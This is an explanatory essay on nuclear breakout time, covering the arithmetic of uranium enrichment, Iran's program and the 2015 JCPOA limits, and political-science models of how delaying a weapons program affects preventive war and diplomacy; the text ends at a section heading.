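# Breakout time and the value of delaying nuclear proliferation without stopping it

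## What breakout time measures and how it is calculated

Breakout time is the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one nuclear weapon, once it decides to. Intelligence agencies and arms-control analysts use it to gauge how close a country is to a bomb. In the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, diplomats also used it to set a target of at least one year for Iran.

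Once a country has learned to make bomb material, outsiders can take away its equipment but not its knowledge, so they often try to lengthen its breakout time instead. According to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations*, the negotiators' realistic goal in 2015 was to make breakout a harder and less attractive choice for Iran, since they could not make it impossible. The value of such a policy depends on how much time it actually adds and how that time is used.

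### The treaty and the two routes to a bomb

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, the five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) keep their arsenals but promise to pursue disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return they get access to civil nuclear technology. Most countries have joined, but India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and North Korea withdrew in 2003.

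The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body in Vienna linked to the United Nations, uses safeguards to check that members without weapons keep their promise. Safeguards are the accounting and inspections meant to detect diversion of nuclear material from peaceful use. The IAEA acknowledges in its safeguards glossary that it cannot give absolute assurance. It aims to deter cheating by making early detection likely.

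Civil and military nuclear programs share much of their technology. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% U-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction; nearly all the rest is U-238. Enrichment raises the U-235 share, usually by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in centrifuges. Power reactors typically use uranium with less than 5% U-235, some research reactors use 20%, and weapons use about 90%. Weapons can also be made with plutonium. A reactor turns some of the U-238 in its fuel into plutonium, and a reprocessing plant then separates the plutonium chemically from the spent fuel.

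A country can therefore get most of the way to a bomb without breaking the treaty. In *Separation Theory*, Barzashka and Oelrich calculate that an enrichment plant just large enough to fuel one big power reactor could instead produce enough material for 20 bombs in a year. Specialists use the term nuclear latency for having the technical means to build a bomb without having built one. US intelligence agencies put Iran in this category in 2007, when they judged that it had the technical capacity for a bomb but had halted its weapons program in 2003.

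Simon Henderson of the Washington Institute, a think tank on Middle East policy, distinguishes two senses of a latent nuclear state "breaking out". In the legal sense, the state abandons its commitments under the NPT. In the technical sense, it reaches weapons capability before diplomacy or force can stop it. Breakout time refers to the technical sense and, by convention, assumes that the state rushes to produce fissile material at sites it has declared to inspectors. Producing the material at secret sites is called sneak-out. Breakout time excludes weaponization, the further work of turning the material into a usable weapon.

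Breakout time ends when a state has one "significant quantity" of fissile material, the IAEA's yardstick for one bomb's worth. The IAEA defines this as the approximate amount at which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. It allows for losses in manufacture, so it is larger than the smallest amount that could explode. A significant quantity is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of U-235 for highly enriched uranium, which comes to about 27.8 kg of uranium metal at 90% enrichment.

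### From separative work to months

An enrichment plant splits a stream of uranium, the feed, into a product richer in U-235 and a waste stream, the tails, with less of it. Engineers measure the effort this takes in separative work units (SWU) and rate a centrifuge by how many SWU it can deliver in a year.

The unit goes back to the physicist Paul Dirac. In 1941, as Barzashka and Oelrich recount, he gave every batch of uranium a "value" that depends on its mass and its enrichment. Separative work is the value of the two streams that come out, minus the value of the stream that went in. MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001) has the standard formula, which in slightly simplified notation reads:

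S = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f)

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln( x / (1 − x) )

S is the separative work. P, W and F are the masses of uranium in the product, waste and feed, in kilograms, and p, w and f are the corresponding fractions of U-235, so 90% is written as 0.90. V is Dirac's value function, x is the fraction it is applied to, and ln is the natural logarithm. V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and grows as the mixture approaches either pure isotope.

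Enrichment neither creates nor destroys uranium, so the mass of the feed equals the mass of the product plus the mass of the waste: F = P + W. The same holds for the U-235 alone, so F × f = P × p + W × w, where f, p and w are the fractions of U-235 in the feed, product and waste. Combining the two equations gives the feed needed for a chosen product: F = P × (p − w) / (f − w).

To make one significant quantity from natural uranium, a plant must produce 27.8 kg at p = 0.90 from feed with f = 0.00711. If the waste, or tails, is 0.3% U-235 (w = 0.003), the plant must take in about 6,070 kg of natural uranium and discard about 6,040 kg. The three terms of the formula are roughly 49 + 34,856 − 29,541, or about 5,360 SWU, which is also Barzashka and Oelrich's figure. Raising the tails to 0.4% reduces the work to about 4,740 SWU but increases the feed to about 8,000 kg.

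Iran's first-generation centrifuge, the IR-1, delivers about 1 SWU a year. Five thousand of them would need 11 to 13 months to make one bomb's worth of material from natural uranium.

### Why a stock of enriched uranium shortens the time

The result changes sharply if the feed is already enriched. Henderson's Washington Institute article uses a spreadsheet by Richard Garwin, the physicist who designed the first test of a hydrogen weapon, to compare three kinds of feed at 0.4% tails. The first three rows below use the article's per-kilogram figures. The last row, for 60% enriched uranium, and all the totals and times come from the same formula.

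| Feed | SWU per kg of 90% uranium | SWU for one significant quantity | Time with 5,000 IR-1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.711%) | 170.4 | about 4,740 | about 11 months |
| 3.67% enriched | 63.3 | about 1,760 | about 4 months |
| 19.75% enriched | 17.7 | about 490 | about 5 weeks |
| 60% enriched | 4.4 | about 120 | about 9 days |

Enrichment percentages can be misleading because they don't directly show how much U-238 the plant has already removed. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of U-238 for each atom of U-235. Uranium enriched to 3.67% has 26, and uranium enriched to 19.75% has four. Although 3.67% seems far from weapons grade, the plant has already done more than 60% of the work of getting there. At 20% it has done about nine-tenths.

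The stock must also be big enough. At these tails, producing 27.8 kg of weapons-grade uranium takes about 760 kg of uranium enriched to 3.67%. A smaller stock still saves time, but the state must enrich natural uranium to make up the difference, so negotiators bargain over the amount of low-enriched uranium as well as over centrifuges. The 2015 deal capped Iran's stock at 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 3.67%, which contains only about 200 kg of uranium.

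After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran accumulated uranium enriched to 20% and then to 60%, and added better centrifuges. Official estimates of its breakout time fell accordingly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), a State Department official put the time at as little as one week in March 2022, and the US Defense Intelligence Agency said "probably less than one week" in May 2025.

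### Which assumptions move the answer

The formula is exact, but analysts have to estimate the numbers they put into it, starting with the output of each centrifuge. In the Washington Institute's fact sheet *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* (2015), Olli Heinonen, a former deputy director-general of the IAEA for safeguards, put the IR-1's actual output at 0.75 to 1 SWU a year. At the lower figure, the 5,000 machines in the worked example need 15 to 17 months. The IR-1 is well documented in years of IAEA reports. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) also cites a newspaper report that the United States runs its own IR-1s to test its assumptions. Newer machines lack a comparable public record. Heinonen rated the IR-2m at 5 SWU a year, while Henderson gives a range of 3 to 5. On Heinonen's figure, 1,000 IR-2ms match 5,000 IR-1s.

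Estimates also differ because the number of working centrifuges can change during a dash. Heinonen counted about 9,000 IR-1 centrifuges running in Iran and another 9,000 installed but idle. He estimated that breakout with the running machines would take six to seven months starting from natural uranium, or three months starting from Iran's stock of 3.5% uranium. If Iran switched on the idle machines too, it could break out in about three months from natural uranium, or four to six weeks from the 3.5% stock.

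Machines in storage raise the same problem more slowly, because technicians must first reinstall them. Suppose a state starts with 5,000 IR-1s, needs 5,000 SWU, and reinstalls 1,000 stored machines a month from the first day. It finishes in about seven months instead of twelve. That rate is hypothetical, but analysts who disagree about the real rate will disagree by months about breakout time. The chapter *Uranium* in a guide to the 2015 deal by Harvard's Belfer Center reports that some outside experts thought Iran could cut a few months or more from the official one-year estimate by reinstalling stored machines, improving the IR-1, rearranging its plant for high enrichment or building up more low-enriched uranium.

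Other factors push the estimate up. The formula describes an ideal plant with no breakdowns. Iran had arranged its centrifuges to make reactor fuel, and rearranging them to make weapons-grade uranium efficiently would take time. It had also never practiced the final step. According to the Belfer paper, Iran's leaders could not calculate their own breakout time with confidence. That uncertainty probably helps to deter a breakout attempt, because a state that takes longer than expected bears the consequences.

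The most important input, the stock of enriched uranium, has been unknown since June 2025. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites that month, and Iran shut inspectors out of them. In November 2026 the IAEA still could not verify the location or state of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Breakout estimates depend heavily on this stock. *Disruption or Dismantlement*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies analysis from soon after the strikes, estimated roughly one to three months if Iran could still reach its whole stock, and at least six to twelve months if the 20% and 60% material was destroyed or buried. Both scenarios assumed that Iran had thousands of undeclared centrifuges in storage, which nobody outside Iran could count.

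### What the number leaves out

A state that has enriched enough uranium hexafluoride gas for a weapon must still convert it to metal, shape the metal, and combine it with the explosive and other parts of the device. To use the weapon against a target, it must also fit it to a missile or aircraft. Estimates of how long these steps take vary more widely than estimates of breakout time. The Congressional Research Service reports that US intelligence assumed in 2015 that Iran would need one year, and that a State Department official again said about a year in 2022. General Mark Milley, then the highest-ranking US officer, said "several months" in 2023. A leaked Israeli assessment from 2020, which the Arms Control Association cites, estimated two years.

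Estimates vary partly because they are for different kinds of weapon. CSIS reports that before the 2025 strikes, US analysts estimated Iran would need at least three months to build a deliverable weapon, while Israel's Mossad estimated 15 days for a crude device. A government that fears any nuclear explosion will feel more urgency than one that fears a missile warhead, even if both have the same intelligence.

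The time needed to build a weapon also depends on the order of the work. In 2015 US intelligence assumed that Iran could do its enrichment and its weaponization side by side, so that a year of each made a year in total. If weapon designers wait until the material is ready, outsiders have more time to respond after breakout. But the designers could finish beforehand, in laboratories that are much easier to hide than an enrichment plant, and then breakout time is nearly all the time outsiders have. The IAEA plans for something close to this worst case. It assumes that the conversion facilities exist and that the other parts of the device are built and tested, so it allows one to three weeks to turn highly enriched uranium compounds into finished metal components.

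Breakout time does not account for secret sites. This matters because US intelligence long thought that Iran, if it tried to build a bomb, would more likely use secret plants than declared ones. Heinonen recalled how often hidden work had come as a surprise: the Soviet centrifuge program ran for years without detection, Iraq's and Libya's programs escaped early notice, and Syria's reactor and North Korea's centrifuge plant both came with little warning. A long breakout time at declared sites may even make the secret route more attractive. However, the Congressional Research Service notes that neither the US government nor the IAEA has publicly described evidence of covert production of bomb material in Iran.

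The one-bomb yardstick has critics too. The Arms Control Association thinks it very unlikely that a state would risk war for a single untested weapon, and argues that a plan for several bombs would take longer and give others more time to notice. This argument is persuasive for a state that starts from natural uranium, which would need about as long for the second bomb as for the first. It is much weaker for a state that already has a large enriched stock. Before the 2025 strikes, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes*, Iran could have made material for one bomb within days and for as many as ten within weeks.

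The last omission, and probably the largest, is intent. Breakout time assumes a decision to break out and doesn't measure how likely that decision is. Iran's breakout time fell from about twelve months in early 2019 to between three and six months by June 2020, yet US officials saw no decision to build a weapon. It stood at about a week from 2022 to 2025, and in 2025 US intelligence still publicly assessed that Iran was not building one. These facts don't show why Iran held back. Its leaders may not have wanted a bomb, or they may have wanted one but feared what would happen if inspectors caught them before they had it.

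The Arms Control Association also warns that if governments treat the completion of one significant quantity as the last moment at which anyone can stop a bomb, a short breakout time becomes an argument for bombing first. The association supported the 2015 deal and had reason to resist that argument, but it is correct that a country with enough material must still build the weapon, which may leave some time to intervene.

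### How long is long enough

A breakout time is neither good nor bad until somebody compares it with the time needed to stop the dash. CNAS, the Center for a New American Security, builds the comparison into its definition. It says a state has a breakout capability when it could make the material so quickly, or so secretly, that others could not detect it and respond in time. The condition for safety is then:

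breakout time > time to detect + time to decide + time to respond

Heinonen gave rough figures for the right-hand side. If Iran did not try to hide a violation, inspectors would see it within two weeks at worst. The IAEA's board of member governments would need another week or two to take formal action, such as referring the matter to the UN Security Council. If Iran hid the violation, inspectors would depend on environmental samples, which take at least two months to analyze, and a second round to confirm the first would add about another month. Disputes over what counts as a breach could add many more months.

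Comparing these figures with the table above shows how much time a one-year breakout would leave for a response. A state that starts its dash from a sufficient stock of 20% uranium, with 5,000 IR-1s, finishes in five weeks, before the first samples come back from the laboratory. If the dash takes twelve months, other governments have about nine months to respond after a slow, contested detection, and eleven after a quick one. Nine months is ample for an air strike but probably too short for sanctions. The right target therefore depends on the intended response, and a government that wants time for diplomacy needs a longer breakout time than one that is ready to bomb.

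Either side of the inequality can change. Fewer centrifuges and a smaller uranium stockpile lengthen breakout time, and closer inspection shortens detection time. In February 2021, Iran stopped allowing the extra monitoring under the deal. The Arms Control Association's *The Status of Iran's Nuclear Program* lists, among the results, a greater risk that Iran could break out between two inspections. Inspectors follow a related rule. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the time they allow themselves to detect a diversion should roughly match the time a state would need to turn the diverted material into weapon components. That time is weeks for highly enriched uranium and, by the IAEA's own figures, three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium.

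Heinonen also described a way around the scheme, which he called "creep-out". A state lets its stock rise slightly above the agreed limit, then slightly further, without ever committing a breach large enough to trigger a response. Its breakout time shrinks while the other parties argue over whether it has violated the agreement.

The time to decide is the hardest to estimate, because it depends on politics. In the Brookings paper *Preventing a Nuclear-Armed Iran* (2014), Robert Einhorn, a former US official who worked on the Iran negotiations, argued that early detection and a long breakout time would deter Iran only if its leaders also expected a firm and very damaging response. He therefore wanted the Security Council to commit in advance to meeting urgently if Iran broke out, the US president to say publicly that he would use force if other efforts failed, and Congress to authorize that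 force beforehand. Einhorn meant these steps as signals to Tehran, but they would also have cut weeks or months of argument from the time to decide.

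## Two models of what a delay is worth

A delay can be useful even if outsiders do nothing with it, because a state that still lacks a bomb may decide it no longer wants one after its government falls, a threat recedes, or its budget shrinks. Specialists call a state's decision to stop a weapons program or give up weapons it holds nuclear reversal. The first model uses simple arithmetic to show how much the chance of reversal can add to the value of a delay, and how easily that added value disappears. In the second, used by political scientists who study war, the slowed state and its rival both react to the delay, and slowing a program can make a bomb more likely.

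### Waiting for a state to give up

Suppose that a state without a bomb abandons its program with probability h in any given year. It keeps going for one year with probability 1 − h, and for n years in a row with probability (1 − h)^n. The chance that it gives up at some point during a delay of n years is therefore:

1 − (1 − h)^n

If h is 5%, a ten-year delay has a 40% chance of ending the program. (The 5%, like the other inputs here, is illustrative and not an estimate for any country.) The first five years contribute 23 percentage points and the next five about 17, because the program can be abandoned in the later years only if it survives the early ones.

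The calculation assumes that the method of delay does not change h. Sanctions, sabotage and bombing can all raise or lower it. They make a program more expensive, which may help its opponents at home. They may also convince leaders that they need a bomb to be safe, and make giving up the program look like surrender. If coercion makes the state more determined and h falls to 2%, the program has only an 18% chance of ending during the same ten-year delay. A 40% chance would require a delay of about 25 years.

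Hardening also lowers h during the years the program needed anyway. If left alone, a state that is five years from a bomb, with h at 5%, has a 23% chance of giving up in time. A measure that adds five years but reduces h to 2% lowers that chance to 18%, even though it doubles the time available. The measure raises the chance only if h stays above about 2.5%.

### When a setback speeds a program up

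The delay may also be shorter than the damage suggests, because a state can respond by working harder. Net delay is the time a measure costs a program, minus the time the program regains by working harder or taking another route:

Net delay = D − (1 − r) × T

D is the time lost to the setback, T is the time the program still needed before the setback, and r is the fraction of T that the remaining work takes once the state has redoubled its effort. Suppose a program has ten years to go, a setback delays it by three, and the government then adds enough money and staff to do the remaining work in 60% of the time. The state spends three years recovering and six years finishing, so it has a bomb after nine years instead of ten, and the net delay is minus one year.

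The break-even value of r is 1 − D/T, or 0.7 in this example. If the state can cut the remaining work by more than 30%, it finishes sooner than it would have without the setback. When the program has only two years left, a state with r = 0.6 regains less than ten months, so the same setback produces a net delay of 2.2 years. Early setbacks are riskier in this respect because they leave more work to speed up, but a government that waits until the last moment may act too late.

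D is easier to estimate than r because analysts can count wrecked centrifuges. Estimating r requires predicting how a government will react, and even years later nobody can observe how fast the program would have run if outsiders had left it alone.

### The commitment problem

Neither calculation includes the rival's decision whether to fight. War is destructive, so two governments that expect the same outcome should both prefer to agree on it in advance. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon analyzed why they sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers was the commitment problem, which Robert Powell developed further in 2006. A rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength, so its rival may prefer to fight now. Kocher explains in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* that both sides would prefer a guarantee to a war, but both know the guarantee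 will be worthless once the rising state is dominant. The result can be a preventive strike, an attack meant to stop a future shift in power when no attack by the target is imminent.

In a simple example, state A is stronger than state B, which wants a bomb. They are dividing something worth 1 a year, such as territory or influence. A would win a war with probability 0.7, and the winner would take everything, but each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 a year from fighting. War is therefore worth 0.6 a year to A and 0.2 to B, so any settlement that gives B between 0.2 and 0.4 is better for both than war.

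Suppose B gets the bomb and A's chance of winning falls to 0.4. Fighting is now worth 0.5 to B, so B will insist on at least that much. That leaves A with at most 0.5, less than the 0.6 it could have had by fighting earlier. B could offer in advance to settle for 0.3 forever, and both would do better than in a war, but nothing would force B to keep that promise once it had the bomb.

### How a slower program can escape attack

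Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe added a nuclear program of uncertain speed to this problem. They concluded in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016) that policies meant to reduce proliferation by delaying programs may instead encourage it.

Their simplest version has a program with one stage. In each period, A either attacks or offers B a share of the prize. B can accept the offer or go to war. If B accepts, it works on its bomb for that period and succeeds with a fixed probability. A war settles everything for good. Bas and Coe show that, without an agreement to stop, B always continues its program, and that A attacks at once when:

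δλ(1 − pₙ − c_B) / (1 − δ(1 − λ)) > 1 − p + c_A

The symbols have these meanings:

- p is A's chance of winning a war before B has the bomb, and pₙ is its chance afterwards.
- c_A and c_B are the costs of war to A and B in each period, as fractions of the prize.
- λ is the probability that B's program succeeds in any one period.
- δ is the discount factor, the value today of one unit received a period later.

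The left side is the average share B can expect if A lets the program run. Once B has the bomb, it receives 1 − pₙ − c_B. Before that, A can keep the whole prize in examples like this one, because B would rather wait for a bomb than fight without one. The rest of the left side, δλ / (1 − δ(1 − λ)), is the share of the discounted future that B expects to spend with a bomb. The right side is the largest average share A can concede and still do as well as it would in a war. B would give up more than the whole prize to avoid an attack, but it has no more to give.

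With the numbers from the example above and δ = 0.95, A attacks if λ is greater than about 0.21. If a period is a year, that means a program with better than about a one-in-five chance of success each year. Now suppose that export controls or sabotage slow the program from λ = 0.25 to λ = 0.15:

| | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for a bomb if nobody attacks | 4 years | 6.7 years |
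| B's average share if nobody attacks | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Largest share A will tolerate | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| A's choice | Attack | Let the program run |
| Resulting value to A, per year | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Resulting value to B, per year | 0.20 | 0.37 |

The slowdown adds less than three years to the average wait, but it changes the outcome from an immediate war to a bomb that B is certain to get eventually. At λ = 0.25, B ends up with 0.20, which is what A would have conceded to a B with no program, so even a small budget cost would make starting one a bad investment. At λ = 0.15, the program is worth an extra 0.17 a year, which gives a state that would have been deterred by fear of attack a reason to start one.

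A also gains from the slowdown because it avoids the cost of a war, but its payoff rises only from 0.60 to 0.63. The delay fails if A's overriding aim is to keep B from getting a bomb, but succeeds modestly if A cares about its overall payoff.

This result depends on the inputs. In his thesis *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, which contains an early version of the model, Coe (2012) considered war costs of 0.01 to 0.05 plausible and assumed that a bomb would give B at most even odds (pₙ ≥ 0.5). The example above goes beyond both limits. At the edge of his ranges, with p = 0.7, pₙ = 0.5 and costs of 0.05, the threshold is about 0.18 and the same slowdown still prevents the attack. But if A is much stronger (p = 0.9) and war costs each side only 0.03, the threshold falls to about 0.02 and A attacks at either speed. If the two sides' combined war costs exceed the shift in power, p − pₙ, A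 never attacks. Delay therefore changes the decision mainly between these cases, when the attacker is only moderately stronger or war is expensive.

### Waiting until success seems near

In the one-stage model, A attacks immediately or never, but real governments often watch a program for years first. Bas and Coe therefore split the program into two stages and made A's intelligence imperfect. B completes the first stage with probability ε in each period. From the second stage, it gets a bomb with probability λ, and it can complete both stages in the same period. A learns B's stage with probability σ in each period and otherwise learns nothing.

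If A would tolerate a program it knew to be in the second stage, it never attacks. Otherwise it waits, and attacks when it sees that B has reached the second stage or when k periods have passed without news. A chooses k by weighing the benefit of postponing a war against the growing risk that B will finish.

A grows more suspicious with each period that passes without news. If ε = 0.3 and λ = 0.1, Bas and Coe's formula puts the chance that B has reached the second stage at 28% after one period, 60% after three and 77% after five. If the second stage is easier, with λ = 0.5, A's estimate never rises above about 43%, because if B had got that far, it would probably have a bomb by now.

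Chance therefore decides much of what happens. Coe describes four typical courses:

- B succeeds before A expects it to, as the Soviet Union did in 1949.
- A discovers that B is close and attacks.
- A hears nothing for a long time and attacks on suspicion.
- A prepares to attack on suspicion, but then learns that the program is still rudimentary and goes back to watching. Coe suggests that this fits the crises over Iraq in the 1990s.

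An attack on suspicion may be what Coe calls a "mistaken" war, in which B does want a bomb but A has overestimated B's progress.

The effect of a delay now depends on its size. A small slowdown of the second stage leaves k unchanged, since governments don't reconsider their policy every day, and it lowers the chance that B gets a bomb before A attacks. A larger slowdown usually makes A more patient. According to Bas and Coe, this extra patience generally raises the chance of proliferation more than the slower work lowers it. They base this result on simulations and found exceptions, mainly where the first stage is hard and the two stages are about equally difficult.

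Suppose, for illustration, that ε and σ are both 0.3 and that A attacks after one period without news. If λ is 0.4, B gets its bomb with probability 15%. If sabotage reduces λ to 0.3 and A doesn't change its policy, the probability falls to 11%. But if A responds by waiting two periods instead of one, it rises to 26%. The extra period gives B another attempt, and another chance that A will see the program still in its first stage and restart its wait.

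Similarly, better monitoring detects more programs in the second stage but also reassures A about programs in the first. When ε and λ are 0.3 and A attacks after one silent period, raising σ from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the chance of a bomb from 10% to 14%. If A attacks only on definite evidence, the same change reduces the chance from 81% to 46%. If A is willing to attack on suspicion, better monitoring also lowers the risk of attacking a program still in its first stage.

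Bas and Coe also compared the model with history. Preventive attacks followed in about 6% of cases where analysts thought a nuclear weapon was less than four years away, compared with 1.9% of other cases, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*.

### Why deals come early or late

In Coe's version, a deal is possible only if A would attack without one. War is the only thing in the model that destroys value, so without a risk of war the two sides save nothing by agreeing. A could still pay B to stop, but it would rather accept B eventually getting the bomb than pay what B would require.

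B must also find it worthwhile to keep the deal. For a program that A knows to be in its last stage, Coe derives this condition:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × (c_A + c_B) ≥ λ × (p − pₙ)

Here τ is the chance in each period that A detects cheating. The left side is B's expected punishment, which is the benefit of avoiding war multiplied by the chance that A detects the cheating or that B's success exposes it. The right side is what B expects to gain by cheating.

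Suppose τ is 0.6 in the earlier example with p = 0.7, pₙ = 0.4 and costs of 0.1. At λ = 0.6, cheating is too tempting for any deal to hold. Slowing the program to λ = 0.4 makes a deal possible, but slowing it further, to 0.15, makes one impossible again, because A would no longer go to war and B knows it. Delay and diplomacy can therefore help or undercut each other, depending on how fast the program is moving at the start.

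Bas and Coe returned to the question in *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018) and found that deals are most likely either early, when a program is rudimentary, or late, when the rival state believes the program is close to success. Deals are unlikely in between. In their account, the threat of immediate conflict enforces a late deal, while only the threat of sanctions enforces an early one. But a late deal must be more generous, because a state that is close to a bomb has more to give up.

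This creates a problem for early diplomacy, because a state that expects a better offer later will refuse the early one and keep working toward a bomb, perhaps without much interest in having one. A might try to prevent this by vowing never to make a late offer, but the vow is hard to believe because A would still prefer a late deal to a war. Coe suggests that A's reputation with other would-be proliferators could make the vow credible, although his model has only two states and so can't be used to test the idea.

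### Attacking on suspicion

In Bas and Coe's model without a deal, B pursues a bomb even while A is watching, but Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that B won't decide to build a bomb if A can observe that decision perfectly. A bomb takes years to build, so A can strike before B gets any benefit, and B has no reason to pay for a program that A will destroy. On their account, preventive war over a weapons program requires uncertainty. B may hope to finish a bomb before A can stop it, and A, knowing this, may strike without conclusive evidence.

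The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Bas and Coe treat the program as free, whereas Debs and Monteiro give it a cost. In the one-stage example above, even a small cost was enough to deter a B that expected an attack. If a program has a cost, A can deter it with imperfect monitoring as long as the gain from a bomb, multiplied by the chance of escaping detection, is no larger than that cost. If a bomb is worth ten times what the program costs, A must be able to detect at least nine programs in ten.

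Delay is more useful in this model because a longer program offers more chances to detect it and more time to strike, which makes it easier to deter. But this benefit depends on the program staying visible. If pressure on declared sites pushes the work into secret ones, detection becomes less likely, which can cancel the benefit of the extra years and make an attack based only on suspicion more likely.

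A war launched on suspicion can be mistaken in a more basic way than in Coe's model, because the target may have no program at all. Debs and Monteiro's main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. As Kocher summarizes it, the Bush administration believed that Saddam Hussein had a nuclear program, and he did not. David Lake, a political scientist who had written about the same war, objected on the blog Duck of Minerva that there was little uncertainty, since practically everyone in the administration was convinced that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction. His objection weakens the claim that leaders weighed the odds and decided they couldn't take the risk. It doesn't make mistaken wars less likely, since a government that is sure and wrong can also attack a program that doesn't exist.

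### What the models leave out

The biggest simplification in Bas and Coe's model is that war ends the contest. Coe excludes containment and limited strikes, which states have often used to put pressure on nuclear programs. He also concedes that a real attacker might lose, and that a defeated state eventually recovers its sovereignty and can decide again whether it wants a bomb. If an attack delays the bomb by only a few years, it is worth less than the formula assumes, and A may have to attack repeatedly. But a limited strike costs much less than an invasion, which makes attacking more attractive. The threshold for λ could therefore move in either direction.

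The model also keeps A's position fixed while A waits, so A cannot use the time to build defenses, find allies or improve its intelligence, although these are common reasons for wanting a delay. B responds to a setback by working harder in the net-delay calculation but not in this model, so a measure that reduces λ this year cannot raise it later.

Finally, B wants a bomb in every period, so delay without an attack or a deal only postpones the result. Adding the reversal probability from the first calculation changes this. Suppose A does not attack, and each year B has a 5% chance of giving up before it makes its next attempt. With λ = 0.25, B has a 17% chance of giving up before it succeeds. Slowing the program to λ = 0.15 raises that to 26%, so A gains from delay even if it does nothing else. But if the pressure that slowed the program also makes B more determined, and B's yearly chance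 of giving up falls to 2%, the probability drops to 12%, and A would have done better to leave the program alone.

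## The 2015 Iran nuclear deal and the one-year target

In July 2015 Iran and six other countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program and closer inspection, and the others agreed to lift their nuclear-related sanctions. President Barack Obama had defended the deal that April by telling NPR (2015) that US intelligence put Iran's breakout time at two to three months, and that the deal would keep it at a year or more for over a decade.

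A State Department official later told the Congressional Research Service that breakout time had helped quantify US goals and organize the bargaining over enrichment. The United States reportedly opened with a limit of 1,500 IR-1 centrifuges, according to a February 2015 critique from the Foreign Policy Research Institute. Iran insisted on keeping several times as many, so a one-year breakout time required a much smaller stock of enriched uranium.

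### The limits that produced the year

Before the deal, Iran had installed more than 18,000 IR-1 centrifuges and about 1,000 of the more powerful IR-2m. The *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (E3/EU+3 and Iran, 2015) limited Iran for ten years to enriching with 5,060 IR-1s, all at its main plant at Natanz. The surplus machines went into storage there under IAEA monitoring. For 15 years, Iran could keep 1,044 IR-1s at Fordow, a smaller plant deep underground, but no uranium. It also had to reduce its enriched uranium from about 10,000 kg to 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride by selling or diluting the rest.

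The caps on machines and material reinforced each other. For an ideal plant whose IR-1s each deliver 1 SWU a year, the enrichment formula gives these times to one significant quantity:

| | Ample stock of 3.67% uranium | Stock capped at 300 kg |
|---|---|---|
| 18,000 IR-1s | about 1 month | about 2.6 months |
| 5,060 IR-1s | about 4 months | about 9 months |

Neither cap alone brings the breakout time near a year, and the two together fall a few months short. The other months come from a real plant being slower than an ideal one. *Coming Up Short*, a 2026 analysis, illustrates this with a deliberately simple model. It assumes that Iran starts with 5,000 IR-1s and 300 kg of 3.67% uranium, and each month reinstalls two cascades, or linked groups, of about 170 machines. After seven months Iran has the 1,000 kg of 3.67% uranium it needs for one bomb. Enriching that to 90% would take a little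 under two more months if Iran could rearrange the whole plant instantly. The time needed for the rearrangement brings the total closer to a year.

Iran also agreed not to enrich above 3.67% for 15 years, so it could not build up a stock of 20% uranium.

Iran's potential source of plutonium for a bomb was an unfinished heavy-water reactor at Arak. According to Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal*, the original design could have made one or two bombs' worth of plutonium a year. The agreement required Iran to rebuild the reactor to a design that yields about 1.1 kg of below-weapons-grade plutonium per 250-day cycle. At that rate, producing one significant quantity (8 kg) would take about five years of continuous operation. Iran also promised to ship the spent fuel out of the country for as long as the reactor operated, and to build no reprocessing plant for 15 years.

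### Inspections and expiry dates

Inspectors could visit Natanz daily to detect a breakout attempt early, and instruments there measured enrichment levels continuously. Electronic seals transmitted their status, so inspectors could learn between visits that someone had opened one.

To make sneak-out harder, the agreement extended monitoring to the supplies a secret plant would need. The IAEA could monitor all of Iran's uranium ore concentrate for 25 years, and its centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows (the main spinning parts) for 20. A secret plant would have needed its own hidden sources of uranium and centrifuges.

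If inspectors suspected an undeclared site, Iran had 14 days to satisfy them. If it did not, a commission of the parties had seven days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran had three more to comply. A decision required five of the commission's eight votes, the number held by the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union together. The maximum of 24 days was short compared with the time needed to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, though perhaps long enough to clear out a small laboratory.

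Most commitments had an end date, counted from January 2016, when the deal took effect:

| Commitment | Duration | Lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Enrich only with 5,060 IR-1s | 10 years | January 2026 |
| Stay within 300 kg and 3.67%; no enrichment at Fordow; no reprocessing; no uranium metal | 15 years | January 2031 |
| Let the IAEA monitor rotor tubes and bellows | 20 years | January 2036 |
| Let the IAEA monitor uranium ore concentrate | 25 years | January 2041 |
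| Do no work on nuclear explosive devices | No end date | Never |

### How firm the year was

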